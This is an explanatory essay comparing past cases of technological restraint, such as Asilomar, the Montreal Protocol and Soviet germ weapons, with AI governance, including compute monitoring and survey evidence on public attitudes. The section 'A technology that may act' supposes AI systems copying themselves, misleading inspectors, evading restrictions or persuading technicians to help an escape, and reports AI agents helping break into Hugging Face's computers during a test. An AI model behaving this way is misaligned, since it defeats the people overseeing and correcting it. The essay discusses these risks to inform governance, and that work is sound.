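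Heritable gene editing has more potential customers. It means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on to its own children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third edited child was born the next year. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, although doctors already had safe ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

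By then researchers had agreed for several years that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but one determined scientist with a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment did it anyway. This failure did not end the restraint elsewhere. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. A Russian biologist who said he wanted to repeat the experiment didn't get approval. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo and none explicitly permitted it. The US Congress blocks trials indirectly. Since 2015 its yearly spending laws have barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for them, and a trial without the agency's permission is illegal.

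In 2025 companies entered the field openly. Preventive, a firm in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, also set out to correct inherited diseases in embryos. Preventive says it will not try to start a pregnancy unless its research shows the method is safe. Earlier that year, international societies for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on pregnancies from edited embryos.

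These firms will test the restraint harder than He Jiankui did. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing would help only the few who can't, unless parents wanted to give their children other advantages. Until recently, a sceptic could therefore say that nobody was giving up much. Investors are now betting that there is a market for editing. If the laws still hold in ten years, they will be much better evidence of deliberate restraint than they are today.

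### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. For years some biologists hoped to build one, partly to learn how life works and partly because mirror molecules could make useful drugs, since the body's enzymes break them down slowly. This was a research goal more than a confident prediction, so mirror life is a weaker example of a technology once called inevitable than the other cases are.

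In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium unless strong evidence showed it was safe. They included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack mirror bacteria either. If such an organism could live on nutrients that have no left or right form, it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. The group thought building one would take at least another decade.

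Scientists, funders and officials discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. They have found it harder to agree on which research to restrict. Hardly anyone wants to stop chemists from making individual mirror proteins, which doesn't require a mirror organism. Mirror ribosomes are more contentious. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would make mirror drugs easier to produce, but it would also be one of the largest steps towards a living mirror cell.

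No mirror bacterium is known to exist in 2026, but that would probably be true even without the warning. The case shows that researchers can agree to stop before anyone has invested much, when David Collingridge would have expected change to be easiest. They also gave up little, because they can pursue most of the drugs by other means. The case can't yet show whether they will keep to the agreement once making a mirror cell becomes feasible.

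### Choice or poor economics

One sign that a restraint is having an effect is that people spend money or take risks to get round it. Several governments ran secret nuclear programmes, He Jiankui hid his work from the authorities, and makers of supersonic jets have wanted the overland ban lifted for years. Such people are much harder to find for human cloning, and so far there are none for mirror life. Nuclear weapons are therefore the best of the four examples of resisted temptation, followed by the overland ban.

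In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts draws lessons from three cases that his colleague Jeffrey Heninger investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Italy banned nuclear power, and other countries made plants slow and expensive to build. Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might prevent damage worth $1–10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, yet scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one for covid until several vaccines had been approved.

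Korzekwa finds that social norms were powerful in all three cases, especially when regulators enforced them. He also points to regulators' incentives. People blame officials for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful, so officials tend to be cautious even when caution costs billions.

Korzekwa acknowledges that it is often unclear who could have collected the gains in these cases, which is their main weakness. An earlier vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the world, but perhaps not much to Pfizer or Moderna, which could sell every dose they made anyway. A company has little incentive to pursue a benefit it can't charge for, so passing one up doesn't show much restraint. This is a serious problem for applying the cases to AI because, as he notes, companies clearly expect to capture a lot of AI's value.

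But the line between refusing a technology and finding it uneconomic is less clear than the sceptic assumes. Most products become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. After ten doublings the cost is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of what it was at first. If opponents hold production down to three doublings, it is

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

The restrained technology then costs nearly five times as much as it would have otherwise, and someone who looks only at the price will conclude that it failed in the market. Korzekwa thinks this happened to nuclear power after about 1970, when regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants and so slowed the learning that would have made them cheaper and safer. He attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight. Others put more of the blame on poor project management and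 one-off designs, but whatever the exact share, early restraint can make a technology more expensive, and the high cost can later sustain the restraint.

### Cases without a total

Maas offers a much longer list of technologies that people delayed or abandoned, many of which had looked inevitable at the time. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, wanted a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. According to Maas, though, only a few of the cases involved real concern about risks, treaties, public opinion or international standing. In others, officials thought the technology would not work, lost a bureaucratic fight or ran into political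 upheaval.

Some entries on the list are doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but the cars' batteries also limited their range. The list also includes the US Defense Department's decision in the early 1990s to end a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", which was plainly a delay, since other people built them later.

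The larger difficulty is that people find these cases by looking for them. Anyone who looks for restraint will find some, just as the founders of Mechanize found simultaneous inventions when they looked for those. AI Impacts collects its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature. Its catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains the three that Heninger investigated and a longer set labelled only "plausible", including the genetic engineering of humans, ozone-depleting chemicals and various weapons. Maas has gathered about 160 candidates and says that many need much more analysis.

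Neither list can show what share of dangerous technologies people have held back, because nobody has counted how many they seriously wanted. If all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine, the share would be one in ten if people had wanted 1,600 such technologies, and one in a hundred if they had wanted 16,000. It isn't obvious how anyone would count them, since a technology has no natural unit. Nuclear power, for example, could count as one technology or as thirty reactor designs.

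Maas thinks people undercount the technologies that were refused or stopped. People remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, but a proposal that was quietly dropped may survive only in an archive, if at all. He adds that people often explain such a decision afterwards by saying the technology would never have worked. Both points are reasonable, but they apply equally to ideas that were dropped because they really were unworkable, so not all the missing cases would support his view.

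The cases still refute the claim that people always build whatever they can. One real counterexample is enough, and the history of nuclear proliferation includes many. But the cases don't show how likely the next attempt at restraint is to succeed.

A fairer method is to start with old forecasts and check how all of them turned out. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had experts check the list in 2002, and they judged that fewer than half had arrived on time. Albright didn't set out to separate the innovations that people had refused from those that had proved too hard or too expensive. But his results varied by field, and about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications came true, which gives little reason to expect that AI will stall by itself.

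## Technologies that were redirected, restraints that failed, and how AI compares

People can restrain a technology without giving it up. In the 1970s biologists halted some genetic experiments for a few months, then resumed most of them under safety rules. From 1987 governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, including those used in refrigerators, without giving up refrigeration. Other attempts at restraint failed in secret, and one famous example of restraint largely never happened. These cases give a rough idea of what governments could hope to do about AI.

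### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes might escape and spread, and Mertz gave up the experiment. The historian Yi recounts the episode in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025).

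The worry grew as scientists got better at joining DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, and other leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiments. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

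The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk. At the lowest, scientists wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out and used bacteria too weak to multiply outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying genes for toxins.

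The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, turned the levels into detailed rules in June 1976. Congress considered at least twelve bills on the subject and passed none, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The rules therefore bound only scientists with federal money, though most companies chose to follow them. NIH soon relaxed them. Johnson (1982) reported to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that by July 1981 the agency had exempted a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of such studies.

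*Scientific slop*, an October 2026 article on AI and genomics, counts the Asilomar restrictions on recombinant DNA research as a failure because scientists dropped most of them within a decade as competition grew. But Berg and his co-organisers had planned for the rules to be strictest at the start and to change with the evidence, and the research has never caused an epidemic.

Competition did strain the rules. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter calling for the pause. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and they kept working with the results after discovering the mistake. An observer in a nearby laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to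 know the NIH rules". Copying natural human insulin DNA required a laboratory of the strictest kind, and the biotechnology company Genentech legally avoided this requirement by building an insulin gene from chemicals. In that case the rules steered an industry towards a method with fewer unknowns.

Asilomar was an easy test, because the danger turned out to be small. If the bacteria had been as deadly as some people feared, one laboratory's mistake could have caused a disaster. Pausing was also fairly easy, because few laboratories had mastered the technique, nobody yet had a product to sell, and the scientists depended on public grants. The leading AI companies, by contrast, have products, customers and private investors.

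### Replacing the chemicals that destroyed ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, pushed hairspray out of cans and went into foam packaging. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were drifting into the stratosphere and would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers responded with full-page advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

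Spray cans were easy to change because other propellants cost less. After a few companies began advertising CFC-free sprays, nearly all American manufacturers switched, and in 1978 the US government banned the remaining non-essential uses. Refrigeration was harder to change. In 1985 British scientists reported that Antarctica was losing much of its ozone every spring, and in September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century.

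Many uses of CFCs did not yet have good substitutes. In March 1988, when DuPont, the largest producer, backed ending CFCs, its officials thought alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. The treaty gave companies a reason to develop them faster. It also made staying out expensive, because members restricted trade with non-members. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs, and every country eventually joined.

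The companies had a selfish reason to cooperate. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, said in 1990 that the chemical industry had supported the treaty because its patents on CFCs had run out and it could now sell newer, more profitable compounds. The Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* quotes this remark as a criticism. The industry's motive also helps explain why the treaty worked, since companies that profit from a restriction have little reason to fight it. AI developers might similarly accept limits on more powerful systems if they could keep selling their existing ones.

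Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to UNEP's *Scientific assessment ozone layer depletion 2022* (2022). The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), found that the ozone missing over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. A single year's figure depends partly on the weather, but scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

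Governments had to keep correcting the treaty. Some of the substitutes, called HFCs, spared the ozone layer but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut them too. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces continuing ozone damage to this exemption.

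Ozone protection could work despite such gaps because the damage depends roughly on the total amount of chemicals released, so cutting production by 99% removes most of the harm even if some cheating continues. A 99% reduction in dangerous AI systems might help much less if a single remaining system could cause a catastrophe.

### Soviet germ weapons

The organisers of the Asilomar conference kept military uses of recombinant DNA off the agenda. In June 1982 an NIH committee considered forbidding scientists to use the technique to develop biological weapons, but decided the rule was unnecessary. Johnson reports that it did so because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already banned such weapons and the Soviet Union had joined.

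By then the Soviet government had been violating the convention for years. Soon after signing it, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made civilian drugs and vaccines. The whole weapons programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. They produced anthrax and smallpox, and used the new genetic techniques to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

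In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials were suspicious but had no right to inspect the plant. The biologist Vladimir Pasechnik revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

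Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the convention still has no inspections, partly because weapons programmes are so hard to identify. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. They still call the treaty a remarkable achievement because there is no documented case of one state attacking another with germs in the treaty's first fifty years. The Soviet programme, which they don't mention, makes that record harder to explain. The treaty may have discouraged attacks, or generals may have found germs unreliable and preferred nuclear weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 partly because it had nuclear ones.

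### The guns that Japan kept

Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, offered a more hopeful precedent in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In the sixteenth century, the Japanese had used firearms as skilfully as Europeans did. Perrin argued that after 1637 they went back to swords for more than 200 years, and he recommended their example to a world trying to control nuclear weapons. In a review titled *A Giant Step Back*, the historian Watt (1979) enjoyed the story but doubted the lessons Perrin drew from it.

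Japanese historians have since rejected the story too. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) gathers their evidence from the records of local lords. In 1687 the peasants of the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. In one group of mountain villages, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. One lord confiscated 324 guns after a rebellion, but his successor gave them back.

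The authorities controlled how people used guns. Farmers could shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops, and villages kept registers of guns and decided who could be trusted with one. In 1610 the government threatened to kill everyone in any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also largely avoided shooting at each other, even during uprisings.

Japanese guns did fall behind foreign ones, as Allan Dafoe's account of Commodore Perry's arrival requires, but mainly because the country was at peace and its rulers restricted gun-making. Flintlocks, which were easier to fire than the older matchlocks, were known in Japan by 1643 but never caught on. Japan is therefore an example of a strong government with no serious rival steering the use of a weapon. It doesn't support the idea that a whole country once refused guns.

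### The conditions for restraint

Restraint was easier when few people could make the technology, when others could see them making it, and when users had alternatives. It was harder when armies wanted the technology. Fear encouraged restraint only if rivals feared the same thing. Ultraviolet radiation put everyone at risk, so one country's restraint helped the others. By contrast, many Soviet weapons scientists believed that the Americans were also secretly making germ weapons, and that fear gave them a reason to continue.

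These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are more a checklist than a theory. None is strictly necessary. For example, nuclear weapons have enormous military value, yet inspections and alliances have kept them to a few countries.

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) gives much of the information needed to compare AI with these cases. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.

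| Condition | Earlier cases | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A few chemical companies made most CFCs | A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, but anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model |
| Visible activity | Soviet weapons laboratories passed as civilian ones | Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but smuggled chips and new algorithms are easy to hide |
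| Available substitutes | Other propellants replaced CFCs cheaply, and other coolants took longer | Existing and specialised models offer many of the benefits, but not a lead over rivals |
| Modest military value | Armed forces helped to replace CFCs | Demand is high: in July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each |
| Shared fear | Ozone loss threatened every country | Governments fear losing control of AI, but also fear a rival getting ahead |

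AI does well on the first two conditions when governments control hardware, but badly when they have to control software. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Military demand is the clearest disadvantage. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks companies and countries might find it harder to agree to slow AI down than the Cold War powers found it to limit their nuclear weapons.

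### The closing window

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. He imagines an agreement that forbids training runs above a certain amount of computing. Countries would move their larger clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and check on one another.

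The plan focuses on training because training is much easier to detect. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch even small clusters. Deleting the model wouldn't be enough, because training leaves copies on many machines and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The same difficulty weakened the ban on germ weapons.

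Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He judges four to be reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. Three of the reversible ones are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspections, and weak enforcement. The five that are almost impossible to reverse are new ways of building AI, more efficient algorithms, and the creation, release or independent spread of a dangerous model.

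Estimates of how fast algorithms improve show how little time this might leave. According to the studies Barnett cites, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and a secret project could hide 100. The requirement would have to fall by a factor of 1,000. If it falls by a factor of g each year, this takes

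ln(1,000) / ln(g) years

That is about 6.3 years if g is 3, and 1.7 years if g is 60. Better chips would shorten both times. An agreement that limited training but not research might therefore work for a few years and then fail, even if nobody broke it.

Policing research is harder than policing chips, but not hopeless. Barnett points out that few people can currently advance the most capable AI, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret project. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and suspected they were working on a bomb.

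Because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip-making concentrated, develop ways of monitoring chips and require companies to report what their models can do. He says these measures would cost relatively little now and would not commit anyone to a halt. They are a sensible answer to David Collingridge's dilemma because they keep later control possible even if officials don't yet know what they will need to control.

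Barnett's proposal may have greater drawbacks than he suggests. He would restrict direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and have them rent computing from large cloud companies instead, which would give those companies still more power. His ratings of reversibility are also judgements rather than measurements, and MIRI already favours a halt. But his central point, that copied software is harder to recall than hardware, does not depend on agreeing with MIRI about the danger.

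### Which aim is most plausible for AI

Redirecting a technology has worked better than other approaches. Biologists kept splicing genes, chemical companies kept selling coolants, and Japanese farmers kept their guns, all under rules that changed what they did. Governments can apply similar rules to most present uses of AI, requiring more safeguards where the risks are greater. Companies would have reason to comply if the rules let them keep selling their products.

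Slowing AI development is plausible for a limited time. The biologists' voluntary pause lasted months and gave them time to write rules. A pause in training the largest AI models would need the American and Chinese governments to take part, but they could verify it as long as the chips remain in large data centres. A ten-year delay, as in *AI 2040*, would be much harder because governments would also have to restrict research.

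A narrow refusal is more realistic than a broad one. The scientists at Asilomar kept a few experiments off limits and allowed the rest, and a limit on the computing used for training would do much the same for AI. None of these cases is a precedent for permanently refusing a technology that is commercially valuable, militarily useful and easy to copy. A ban on superintelligence would have the best chance of working if it began before anyone knew how to build it cheaply.

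Steering AI through rules about how people use it is not enough if the danger lies in the system itself. Barnett argues that governments wanting high assurance would need largely the same monitoring to steer or slow the most advanced AI as to halt it. They would still have to track chips and inspect data centres if they chose steering because it sounds milder.

### A technology that may act

Someone who accepts the successor narrative could object that all these comparisons miss what is new about AI. Unlike guns or the CFCs controlled by the Montreal Protocol, an AI system might evade restrictions or design a better version of itself. It might copy itself, mislead inspectors or do the research that governments had forbidden to people.

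The objection is partly right. AI agents have already shown some of this behaviour; for example, hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face's computers during OpenAI's test. Restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective if AI could do the research instead. Barnett also discusses a dangerous model that spreads without human help. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and warns that even these might not work.

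Before an AI system exists, people decide whether to make the chips, build the data centres and start the training, and the system cannot resist those decisions. The earlier cases are about choices like these. An AI that is already doing research could influence what people build next, so governments have a reason to act before they depend on it.

Recombinant DNA is the closest of these precedents to AI because bacteria also copy themselves. For the riskier experiments, the scientists at Asilomar required bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, so they did not have to rely on people behaving well after an escape. AI developers could similarly avoid giving a system the access and abilities it would need to run without them. The comparison is limited because an AI system might plan its escape or persuade a technician to help, which a weakened bacterium can't do.

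AI's ability to act makes late correction less reliable. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, and the ozone layer could still recover. If an AI system could resist correction, governments would have to decide how to govern it before developers trained it.

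## Does believing AI is inevitable reduce support for governing it?

Governments that want to control AI before developers train it need voters and officials to think the effort is worthwhile. Belief in inevitability could reduce their support in two ways. People might come to like an outcome because it seems certain, which psychologists call rationalisation. Or they might still dislike it but see no point in passing a law, like the laboratory employee who told Teslo that superintelligence was unstoppable, though not the outcome he preferred. But the belief could also increase support through reactance, in which people resist a restriction because it threatens a freedom they still hope to keep.

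Experiments on elections, traffic laws and smoking bans have found that people sometimes come to favour what seems inevitable (rationalisation) and sometimes resist it (reactance). There is less evidence about AI, and most of it doesn't suggest that people who expect powerful AI have given up on controlling it.

### Making peace with what is likely

Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost showed people different forecasts of the result. Some read that George W. Bush would probably win, and others that Al Gore would. The researchers reported in 2002 that Democrats and Republicans both found a candidate more appealing when they had read that he was likely to win, even if he belonged to the other party. People who supported neither party showed no such change, which suggests that people rationalise a likely outcome mainly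 when they care about it. The study measured how people felt about each result, but not whether they stopped working against it.

Laurin (2008), in *Perceptions of Inevitability and the Motivated Rationalization of Social Inequality*, applied the idea to whole societies. In four experiments, she made a social system seem harder to leave or less likely to change, and participants then defended it more. In a related 2010 experiment by Laurin, Kay and Steven Shepherd, Canadians who read that leaving the country would become harder were more inclined to attribute the pay gap between men and women to real differences between the sexes rather than to unfairness.

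These results suggest that people who fully believed the successor narrative might find reasons to approve of AI taking over, since nobody could emigrate from a world it ruled. The comparison is loose because the Canadians were defending a society they already lived in, whereas rule by AI is still a forecast.

### Why a claim of inevitability can backfire

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, tried to explain why people accept some restrictions and fight others. They told 76 undergraduates that, according to experts, lower speed limits would make cities safer. A control group read nothing more. Another group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would.

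Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did (standardised coefficient 0.26, where zero means no difference). Students who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably than the control group did (−0.18), though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The differences came from students who drove often, for whom the coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40. Those who seldom drove hardly reacted.

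A second experiment, with 258 Americans, tested reactions to a ban on using a phone while driving. People who thought a ban in the United States was certain said that phoning while driving mattered less to them. When there was even a small chance that officials would reject the ban, people said that phoning mattered more, and a larger chance made no clear further difference. A ban in India, which would not affect them, produced neither reaction.

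A claim that AI is inevitable could therefore backfire. Someone who believes it completely may start to see the advantages of a world run by machines. But someone who had hardly thought about superintelligence, and now thinks it very likely but still stoppable, may resist it more strongly than before. If people reacted to AI as the frequent drivers reacted to speed limits, and s is the share whom the claim convinces completely, the average change in attitude would be

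0.41s − 0.40(1 − s)

This is above zero only if s is more than about 49%, so about half the audience would have to believe the claim completely just to keep AI from becoming less popular.

That figure is only an illustration, since the first experiment had about 25 students in each group. Laurin and colleagues also suggest that some restrictions are too abhorrent to rationalise even when they are certain, such as a government arranging all marriages. Human extinction would presumably also be too abhorrent to rationalise.

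The election study also complicates the prediction, because participants came to view a result more favorably when it was likely but not certain. One possible reason is that a new president, unlike a ban on phoning, doesn't take away a particular freedom. If so, how people respond to a forecast of powerful AI may depend on whether they see it as a change in their circumstances or as the loss of something they have now, such as a job or a say in the future.

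For AI developers, the restriction would be a law that limits AI. By the same reasoning, they might value their freedom to build AI more highly if a pause were proposed, but less once it was definitely settled.

### When a change takes effect

The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes three field studies that Laurin published in 2018. In San Francisco, people surveyed just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles began were more positive about it than people surveyed a week earlier. Before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers there reported how much of their smoking they did in those places. Those who answered again once the ban was in force recalled having done a smaller share of their smoking there than they had first reported. Those who answered again just before the ban showed no such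 change.

The third study surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration and once in the three days after it. They viewed his presidency more favourably once it had begun, even if they had preferred another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

In each case people knew the change was coming, yet their views shifted when it arrived. Laurin couldn't randomly decide when a law took effect, so other events may have contributed to the shifts, but the same pattern appeared in three quite different settings. She concluded that polls taken before a policy starts exaggerate the opposition it will meet afterwards.

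If that holds for AI, today's opposition to superintelligence might weaken once people live with it, so a government that needs public support for a ban has a reason to seek it early. Likewise, companies and customers who object to a proposed limit on AI might mind it less within days of its taking effect.

### Managers who thought bias was inescapable

People may also refuse a technology because they think its harms are unavoidable. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, had about 500 American adults with management experience judge two business cases. In one, a technology company was considering software to score job applicants, and 71% of the people the software recommended for technical jobs were men. In the other, a bank's software would charge Latino and Black borrowers slightly more interest than white borrowers.

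Between the two cases, some managers read an article arguing that nobody can fully rid AI of bias, others read one arguing that a biased algorithm may still be fairer than the people it replaces, and the rest read nothing. The fatalistic article reduced managers' willingness to recommend the software by 0.28 standard deviations on a sliding scale. If answers followed a bell curve, that would move a manager from the middle of the group to about the 39th percentile. When managers had to answer yes or no, the article's effect was small enough that it could have been chance. The other article raised willingness to recommend the software by 0.19 standard deviations on the scale.

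Managers who read the fatalistic article also thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely. They remained less willing to recommend the software even when they imagined engineers spending six months on the problem.

So fatalism about a harm can lead to refusal, at least among people who are free to refuse. These managers could reject the software and keep their existing methods. If AI is inevitable, humanity has no such option. The article also included advice to avoid AI altogether, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fatalism from the effect of that advice.

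Still, the result suggests that two predictions in the successor narrative could have opposite effects on support for a ban. Believing that nobody can stop superintelligence may reduce support, while believing that nobody could control it may increase support. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,000 registered US voters in which 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI and 58% opposed companies building it.

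### Political messages about AI

The largest relevant experiment tested political messages about AI and jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read one of three statements by an invented politician, or no statement as a control. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and the balanced one said the future was uncertain and could bring both.

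In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions. The statements changed those shares by the following amounts, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

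People who read the balanced statement wanted more from politicians but were less willing to do something themselves. This is some of the clearest evidence that a message can make readers think the case for governing AI is stronger while making them less willing to help bring it about. Battiston and colleagues conclude more broadly that making AI a political issue reduces mobilisation, but their results don't show this for the pessimistic statement. The fall in willingness to sign came mainly from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand.

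All these effects were small, and the researchers found no remaining differences in policy views when they questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. Someone who works in an AI company and hears every day that superintelligence is coming might respond differently from someone who reads one short statement. Stated support also didn't usually lead to action, since about 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition and only about 3% did.

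*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,142 Americans saw positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI. Together with the optimistic statement about jobs, this suggests that the successor narrative might reduce support for governing AI more by presenting AI as good than by presenting it as inevitable.

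### What people expect and what they want

In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, 67% thought superhuman AI would be developed, and 23% thought technical limits or government would prevent it. Yet 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. Many of those who expect superhuman AI must therefore also support a pause, which would be unlikely if belief in inevitability strongly discouraged people from wanting controls.

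Some people must have held both views, because the shares add up to more than 100%. The smallest possible overlap is

67 + 64 − 100 = 31% for a pause

67 + 73 − 100 = 40% for heavy regulation

So at least three in ten Americans, and possibly as many as 64%, expected superhuman AI and still wanted to pause its development. These views aren't necessarily inconsistent, because respondents said whether they expected superhuman AI, not whether they thought anyone could prevent it.

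The survey also tested how much people knew about what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 77% expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers. High scorers also called more strongly for regulation. They would have supported it less if the main influence on support were a discouraging effect of expecting superhuman AI. But knowledge affects other beliefs too: 79% of high scorers thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Concern about the risks may have outweighed any discouraging effect.

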